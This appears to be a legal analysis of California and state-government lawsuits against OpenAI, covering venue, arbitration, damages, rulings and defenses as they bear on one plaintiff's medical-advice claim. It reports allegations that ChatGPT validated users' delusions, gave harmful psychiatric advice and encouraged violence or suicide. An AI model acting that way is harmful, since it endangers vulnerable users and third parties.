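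Suing Altman can make it easier to question him under oath. California courts often protect top executives from questioning unless they have direct knowledge of the dispute, and a judge is less likely to protect someone who is a defendant. But Altman can file his own demurrer, which adds work and delay. Strict liability claims against him also look weak, because OpenAI, rather than Altman, sold the product.

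### Microsoft, employees and investors

Rita Chesterton sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI and Altman, as Blackburn (2026) reports in *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions*. She accuses both companies of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards, according to Redmond. The estate of Suzanne Adams also sued Microsoft.

Under *Bay Summit v. Shell Oil* (1996), a California case about plastic plumbing, a business that didn't make the final product can be strictly liable for it only if the business profited directly from its sale, played a necessary part in bringing it to market, and had control or substantial influence over how it was made or distributed. Owning part of the company that made the product isn't enough for liability.

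Winters's lawyers give figures that would help with the first two points. They say Microsoft committed $11 billion to OpenAI by early 2023, supplied the computers that trained and ran GPT-4o, and held 27% of the for-profit company in late 2025. Chesterton needs evidence that Microsoft influenced the design or the launch date, and none of this provides it. Winters's lawyers did not name Microsoft as a defendant.

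They did include up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. California lets plaintiffs sue people whose names they don't know and fill in the names later, which can preserve a claim after the usual two-year limit for injury suits has passed. The employees allegedly approved the shortened testing or put features that increase engagement ahead of safety, which is the kind of personal involvement the court required in *Frances T.* The investors allegedly pressed for an early launch, knowing it would mean cutting safety tests. The claim against the investors looks like the weakest of the group, because investors normally have no duty to a company's customers and Winters would have to prove both the pressure and the knowledge.

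### Why people from elsewhere sue in California

Winters lives in Florida and Chesterton in Pennsylvania. Allan Brooks lives in Ontario but sued in Los Angeles, as Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows. Four of the seven November 2025 suits were filed in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco, according to the case numbers in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits, 4 involving suicides* (2025). All seven later joined the coordinated proceeding.

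OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and Altman lives in California, so California courts have jurisdiction over both. Filing there also helps to keep a case out of federal court. A defendant can usually move a case from state to federal court when the two sides come from different states or countries, but not if any defendant is from the state where the plaintiff sued. If Winters had filed in a Florida state court, OpenAI could probably have moved the case.

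Plaintiffs have reasons to prefer a state court. California civil juries don't have to be unanimous, as federal ones normally do. Lawyers in the coordinated proceeding can also share the work of getting documents from OpenAI. Still, Megan Garcia's suit survived a motion to dismiss in federal court, and Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting is in federal court in Florida, where the attack happened.

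Plaintiffs from abroad risk having a California court put their cases on hold so that they can sue at home. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), families from Norway and Sweden sued a California company over heart valves designed and made in the state, and the California Supreme Court upheld an order putting their cases on hold. OpenAI could ask for the same order against Brooks and the Canadian mother who is suing over her daughter's suicide. They would reply that the key witnesses work in San Francisco, but the valve company's records and staff were in California too. A judge can also keep a case and apply the law of the plaintiff's home, and Brooks could then lose the benefit of California's product rules.

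Rosenthal relies on California law, which a federal court could also apply. If he filed in a California state court, his case would probably join the coordinated proceeding. That would give him access to shared evidence, but he might wait longer for his own trial.

### The arbitration clause

OpenAI's terms of use require most American users to take disputes to arbitration, where a hired decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Arbitration produces no precedent and allows very little appeal. It is also private, which would suit a company that wants to keep chat logs and internal emails out of public view.

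It is unclear whether OpenAI has invoked the clause against any of these plaintiffs. It answered the Raines' complaint in court in November 2025. The California Supreme Court held in *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024) that a company can lose its right to arbitrate by acting as if it had accepted a lawsuit in court, even if its delay in seeking arbitration didn't harm the other side. If OpenAI wants to arbitrate with Rosenthal, it should therefore say so early.

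The clause would be of limited use against many of the other plaintiffs. Adam Raine was a minor and could have canceled the contract. California generally treats a wrongful death claim as belonging to the family, so the dead user's agreement usually doesn't bind them. Suzanne Adams's estate isn't suing over a contract she made. The clause is more likely to bind Rosenthal because he is an adult suing over his own use of ChatGPT.

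Even he might keep part of his case in court. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that barred a consumer from seeking, in any forum, an order protecting the general public. OpenAI also has a reason not to push too hard for arbitration, because companies normally pay most of the fees and hundreds of separate arbitrations would be expensive.

### Damages

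The private plaintiffs want compensatory damages for losses such as medical bills and lost income, and for their suffering. California limits what patients can recover for suffering in malpractice suits, but the limit applies only to licensed providers. If a court decided that ChatGPT practiced medicine on Rosenthal, OpenAI couldn't use that limit, because the claim is that it had no license.

Winters, Chesterton and Sam Nelson's parents also ask for punitive damages. Under section 3294 of the Civil Code, an employer pays these only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the malicious conduct or knowingly approved it. Proof that a low-level engineer ignored a warning wouldn't be enough. Altman's decisions therefore matter to a punitive award against OpenAI even in a suit that doesn't name him.

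### Court orders

The private plaintiffs ask for very different orders. The requests below come from Daily Journal, Blackburn and Winters's complaint.

| Suit | Main orders sought |
|---|---|
| *Turner-Scott* (Sam Nelson) | End conversations about illegal drug use; refuse dangerous medical advice; suspend ChatGPT Health until independent safety audits are complete |
| *Chesterton* | Stop validating delusions; warn users prominently about this tendency; recognize possible psychosis |
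| *Winters* | End conversations when someone needs immediate medical help; refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment; destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it; pause consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe |

Ending a conversation with someone who needs urgent care could be dangerous if the last reply doesn't tell the person to call an ambulance. Winters called 911 himself, but someone more confused might need to be told. The ban he requests on diagnosis and treatment questions would also stop ChatGPT from giving the general information that section 2052 allows. The audit requirement in both *Winters* and *Turner-Scott* is easier to defend because it is temporary and leaves the medical judgments to specialists. A judge would have to decide who audits the product and what counts as safe.

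Chesterton's claim that ChatGPT practiced psychotherapy without a license could support an order to end therapy-like conversations altogether. The milder orders that Blackburn describes seem wiser, because a full ban would probably cover ordinary comfort too and invite a First Amendment challenge.

The woman in the stalking suit asked for an emergency order. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended her ex-boyfriend's account but, according to her lawyers, refused her other requests. An account suspension is easy to define and does not affect other users.

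Seeking orders that benefit the public can also help pay for a case, because California lets courts award attorney's fees to people who enforce an important public right. Winters's lawyers cite that law. An order barring ChatGPT from giving individual plans for starting, stopping or changing psychiatric drugs would fit Rosenthal's complaint. It would leave general information available but would not compensate him.

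### The lawyers behind the private suits

A few firms and advocacy groups bring most of the suits. Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, describes itself as a strategic litigation and advocacy organization. It often works with the Social Media Victims Law Center, which Bergman founded in 2021 to apply product liability law to technology companies. Clinics at Yale and Temple universities have helped with individual cases. Edelson represents the Raines and the woman in the stalking suit. Chesterton's lawyers include Matt Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

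One firm can add many suits in a single day. On September 2, 2026, lawyers led by Jay Edelson filed 30 suits for victims of a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to The Guardian (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT induced the attack.

Working together saves money and lets lawyers build on what they learned in earlier cases, but it also spreads mistakes. Winters's complaint refers to a "fatal injury" in California and asks for damages under rules for the estates of dead people, although Winters is alive and lives in Florida. Its closing list of requests also calls the Unfair Competition Law claim the fifth, but the fifth is his licensing claim. Winters can correct these errors, but Rosenthal's lawyers should check the complaint before copying from it.

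An advocacy group may want a public ruling that protects other users, while a client with medical debts may prefer a confidential settlement. The client has the final say on whether to settle.

### The suits by state governments

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Later that month, OpenAI said it was cooperating with a coalition of state attorneys general that was investigating it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). British Columbia sued in September. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on October 14, and Texas sued on October 23.

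The US states rely mainly on laws against deceiving consumers, which let them avoid the causation problem that Rosenthal faces. Florida has to identify what OpenAI told the public and show that it was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but not that any Floridian relied on it and was harmed. To win civil penalties, Florida must also prove that OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

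Florida alleges, for example, that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a way to manage users' healthcare but did not disclose that it can be wrong. A court could find those posts misleading without reading any chat logs. Rosenthal would still have to show what ChatGPT told him and how that made him ill.

OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and that some of the quoted marketing is ordinary boasting. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" may be too vague to count as a factual promise. Florida also cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time. This figure supports Florida's claim that chatbots are unreliable, but it covers several companies' products and is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is safe for someone in a crisis.

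Advertising cases also avoid much of the dispute over Section 230 and the First Amendment, because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. OpenAI could raise both defenses when a state sues over ChatGPT's replies themselves.

Florida adds a public nuisance claim, which treats ChatGPT as a community-wide danger that a court should remove. This claim is riskier because in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a lawful product.

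The eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints. The states accuse OpenAI of creating a false impression of safety, partly through age ratings for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Montana adds privacy claims, and Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states are following an approach that won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, compared with the eight suing OpenAI, seven of whom are Republicans.

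Texas brings one claim under its consumer protection law and another under a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. If a judge counted 100,000 misled Texans as one violation each, the maximum would be $1 billion, so the total could depend more on how violations are counted than on the size of each penalty. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, calls the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual, but Florida and many private plaintiffs had already sued him. A state outside California also has to show that its courts have power over him. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a woman sue a Texas executive in Florida over decisions he had made for his company at its headquarters.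 The court did not rule out such suits in cases of fraud or intentional misconduct, which may be why Florida stresses deception.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate when he sued. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that his campaign's largest donor was Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company and had given nearly $200 million to support Paxton. These are reasons to read Paxton's press releases cautiously, but they don't make the allegations false. Florida made many of the same allegations first, in almost the same words. Ashley Keller, a private lawyer, represents both states (Klibanoff, 2026; Top Class Actions, 2026).

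The states' proposed orders go far beyond advertising. Texas wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. Some of the October 14 suits would restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the models follow human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents could easily order it to correct its claims, but might doubt that a consumer protection law allows a court to supervise AI research. OpenAI says it wants rules that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", but an order against OpenAI alone could not do that.

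Civil penalties generally go to the state. Some of the states also want damages, but Winters can't count on Florida's suit to pay his hospital bills. An order against misleading health advertisements wouldn't compensate Rosenthal for his time in a psychiatric hospital.

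## What courts have decided in the OpenAI cases

As of December 7, 2026, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for a user's suicide, a psychotic episode, harmful medical advice or an attack on someone else. Judges have decided which courts hear some of the suits, who leads them and what the public may see. One judge also issued an emergency order about a user's account.

### Procedural rulings

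On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court heard the petition to coordinate the California suits. He signed his order on February 3. Seven of the plaintiffs who sued in November 2025 had asked him to put eight cases before one judge. The eighth was *Raine*, and Adam Raine's family opposed the request.

Under California law, a judge in Murphy's position must consider whether the cases share important questions, how far each has progressed, and whether separate judges might contradict each other. Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for coordination, but he didn't discuss these factors one by one. The plaintiffs' lawyers gave fuller reasons in their petition, which is attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's order. They wrote that all eight suits were against the same defendants over the same model and would probably meet the same defenses. They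 also expected to search terabytes of data and noted that appeals courts had said little about harm from chatbots.

Reports disagree about how many suits Murphy coordinated. His order lists 12, made up of the eight in the petition and four more that the court learned of in January. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) also gives 12, but calls them wrongful death suits although several of the plaintiffs are alive and suing over their own injuries. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives 13, probably because it included *Knowlton*, which the petitioners had added to a spreadsheet they emailed to the court. Murphy left *Knowlton* out because he had no information that anyone had given proper notice of it. Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT*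 (2026) gives an "initial batch" of 10, which is harder to reconcile with his list.

Daily Journal also reported that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. The order names two plaintiffs who filed an opposition, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. Jay Edelson's firm represents the Raines and, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, also filed the bank's suit, so the objector was probably Edelson or a colleague. The order doesn't give the reasons for the opposition, but delay is an obvious one. The Raines had sued more than two months before the petitioners did, and OpenAI had already answered the Raines' complaint.

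OpenAI supported coordination and had also asked for a stay, meaning a pause in the proceedings. Murphy's order made that request unnecessary by staying all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. Lawyers still had to try to settle existing disagreements over evidence, but they couldn't file discovery motions or continue with demurrers. The stay is one reason the coordinated cases produced no early rulings on the law.

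Murphy also named the First District Court of Appeal, in San Francisco, to review decisions in the coordinated cases. That court may therefore be the first California appeals court to decide whether a chatbot is a product. A published decision would also bind a state trial court hearing Rosenthal's suit.

Judge Ethan Schulman is now overseeing the coordinated cases. In August 2026 he approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers in these roles usually write the joint motions and question the defendants' witnesses for the whole group. Schulman said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, which was a reasonable precaution because the plaintiffs had disagreed about coordination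 itself.

By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Public reports give no trial date for *Raine* or any other coordinated suit, and no timetable for demurrers. California's coordinated cases against social media companies are a rough guide. The judge there ruled on the main demurrer in October 2023, and the first jury verdict came 29 months later, in March 2026. At that pace, even a demurrer ruling in January 2027 would put the first ChatGPT verdict in mid-2029. *Raine* could move faster because OpenAI has already answered the complaint. Judges in coordinated cases often try a few test cases first. Those verdicts don't bind the other plaintiffs, but they affect what both sides will accept in a settlement.

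### The federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate

Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and their estates sued separately. Her estate's case is part of the coordinated proceeding. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued over his suicide on December 29, 2025, in federal court in San Francisco.

In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case or pause it while the state case went ahead. It relied on *Colorado River* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court let federal judges defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of forum shopping, or picking courts for tactical advantage, and of trying to recover twice for the same events. Lyons's lawyers replied that a suit over a suicide is distinct from one over a murder, according to Law360's case page for *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation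 et al*.

Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request on April 13. A federal judge can defer under *Colorado River* only if the state case will resolve the federal one, and Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that it would. His main reason, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, was that ChatGPT could have encouraged violence toward Adams without encouraging Soelberg to kill himself, or the reverse. He added that OpenAI may have known about one of these risks and not the other, which matters for a failure-to-warn claim. He found that no other factor favored waiting. He wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly" misstated the law by treating *Colorado River* as a command, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

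Seeborg ruled only that the federal case didn't have to wait. He didn't consider whether the facts Lyons alleges would entitle the estate to damages, and OpenAI can still ask him to dismiss her claims on the ground that they wouldn't. Headlines saying that OpenAI "can't duck" the suit are accurate but easy to misread as reporting a ruling on liability.

The decision is somewhat encouraging for Rosenthal. If he sued in federal court, OpenAI would have even less reason to ask for a pause, because he isn't a party to any of the state cases that Murphy coordinated. Seeborg's point about warnings is less helpful to him, because it suggests that proving OpenAI knew about the risk of suicide wouldn't automatically prove it knew treatment advice could put someone in a psychiatric hospital.

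Lyons's complaint also accuses OpenAI of practicing psychology without a license. Her claims are for strict liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, so the accusation probably supports one of those rather than being a separate claim. If OpenAI challenges it, Seeborg could become one of the first judges to decide whether a chatbot's replies can violate a licensing law. A state court wouldn't have to follow his ruling, but lawyers on both sides of Rosenthal's case would cite it.

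### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

Families of people killed or injured in the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed seven suits in San Francisco federal court in April 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). They say that OpenAI's system had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that the company never told the police. Edelson's 30 suits followed in September.

OpenAI wanted to keep her ChatGPT conversations under seal. A few days before December 7, a federal judge refused to seal them in full and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Federal courts presume that the public can read what the parties file, so a company that wants secrecy has to justify it. The judge ruled on public access, not on whether anything in the conversations makes OpenAI liable.

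Releasing the shooter's chat logs could still affect the other cases, because plaintiffs and OpenAI accuse each other of quoting selectively. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Once the logs are public, outsiders can check those counts and read ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI also filed Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, and California's courts have a similar presumption of openness. Parts of Rosenthal's own chat history will probably become public if he relies on it, though he would have a good argument for redacting psychiatric details irrelevant to the dispute.

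### The emergency order in the stalking case

Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court issued a temporary restraining order in the stalking suit on April 13, 2026, four days after the anonymous plaintiff sued. He ordered OpenAI to keep her ex-boyfriend's account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She said she was in immediate danger. Police had arrested her ex-boyfriend in January on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and she alleges that he then left a mental health facility because of the state's procedural failure.

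When deciding whether to grant such an order, California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The risk to the woman was serious, and the order would do OpenAI little harm because it had already suspended the account on April 8. Kahn could therefore grant the order without taking a firm view of the woman's claims, and the order isn't a finding that ChatGPT reinforced anyone's delusions.

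The chat logs may prove more important than the account lock. OpenAI said it suspended the account when it first heard about the situation. But the complaint alleges that an automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated his account. It also alleges that an employee restored the account the next day, although his chats named people he was targeting. The logs should show what that employee could have read. No public report gives the outcome of the May 6 hearing.

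An order like this would do little for Rosenthal, because he controls his account, can download his chats, and is suing over a hospitalization that has already happened.

### The merits

As of December 7, 2026, no judge has ruled on a demurrer or motion to dismiss that tests whether the plaintiffs in the health and violence suits have valid claims. So there is no decision in those cases on Section 230, free speech, duty of care, causation or whether ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI has not announced a settlement with any of these plaintiffs.

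The Florida State University case may produce the first such ruling. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and Vandana Joshi replied in October, Law360 reported. The decision would probably deal more with violence against third parties than with advice to a user.

The Tumbler Ridge suits are at an earlier stage. In September, OpenAI asked a California court to dismiss them, arguing that any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On December 7, it also argued that the suits should be dismissed because it had no duty to alert the police. It said it lacks the "special duty to warn" that psychotherapists have when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The figures on refusals and referrals shouldn't matter much on a motion to dismiss.

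The comparison with psychotherapists matters most to Rosenthal's case. If a judge agrees that OpenAI isn't like a therapist, the company will cite that ruling against him. But a therapist's duty to warn protects outsiders, while Rosenthal says ChatGPT harmed the person it was advising. A judge could find that OpenAI had no duty to call the police about one user but owed another user reasonable care in what ChatGPT told him about treatment.

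Schulman will probably have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The same article describes two 2023 decisions he could follow. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, a California trial judge found Facebook "more akin to a service" and dismissed a negligent design claim. A federal judge in the social media addiction cases instead asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product. That approach would help Michael Lines more than Rosenthal, whose complaint is about advice.

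In November 2025, OpenAI filed an answer denying that it caused Adam Raine's death, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). To get a ruling on causation before trial, OpenAI would normally have to seek summary judgment.

OpenAI has already won one such ruling in a defamation case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025. She relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, and she found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. The warnings carried extra weight because the journalist soon established that the story was false. Rosenthal's case is different if he followed the advice he received. But the finding about carelessness shows that a wrong answer from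 ChatGPT may not be enough to hold OpenAI liable. He would need an expert to explain what a careful AI company would have done.

### OpenAI's defenses and Rosenthal's suit

No public report places Rosenthal's suit in the coordinated proceeding, which a federal suit can't join. If he sued in a California state court, someone would have to ask to add the case and notify the other parties. That requirement kept *Knowlton* off Murphy's list. The process can be quick. Tech Justice Law expected the four suits it filed on October 14 to join, Bernard and Hendrix reported, and the San Francisco Focal counted the Habib family's suit among the 33 by December 1.

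In the table, "raised" means OpenAI has taken the position in a court filing, and "argued" means it has asked a judge to rule on it.

| Defense | Raised | Argued | Decided | Meaning for Rosenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal case should wait for the state cases | *Lyons*, March 2026 | Yes | Rejected, April 13, 2026 | If he sued in federal court, his case could probably go ahead |
| The suits belong in a foreign court | Tumbler Ridge, September 2026 | Yes | No ruling reported | Relevant only if he lives abroad |
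| ChatGPT is not a product | Coordinated cases, by May 2026 | Yes, in Florida, October 2026 | No | Could defeat a product claim, but not his licensing theory |
| No duty to warn or protect | Florida State University, September 2026 | Yes, and again in Tumbler Ridge, December 2026 | No | A ruling about warning police would apply only partly to advice given to a user |
| First Amendment | Florida State University, 2026 | Yes | No | A serious obstacle if a judge sees the advice as general information |
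| Section 230 | *Raine*, November 2025 | No motion reported | No | Probably weak, because ChatGPT wrote the advice |
| ChatGPT did not cause the injury | *Raine*, November 2025 | No motion reported | No | Depends on his own medical records and dates |
| Misuse and terms of use | *Raine*, November 2025 | No motion reported | No | The terms could count for more against him than against a minor |
| ChatGPT did not practice medicine | No filing reported | No motion reported | No | The central question in his case, with no ruling yet to guide either side |
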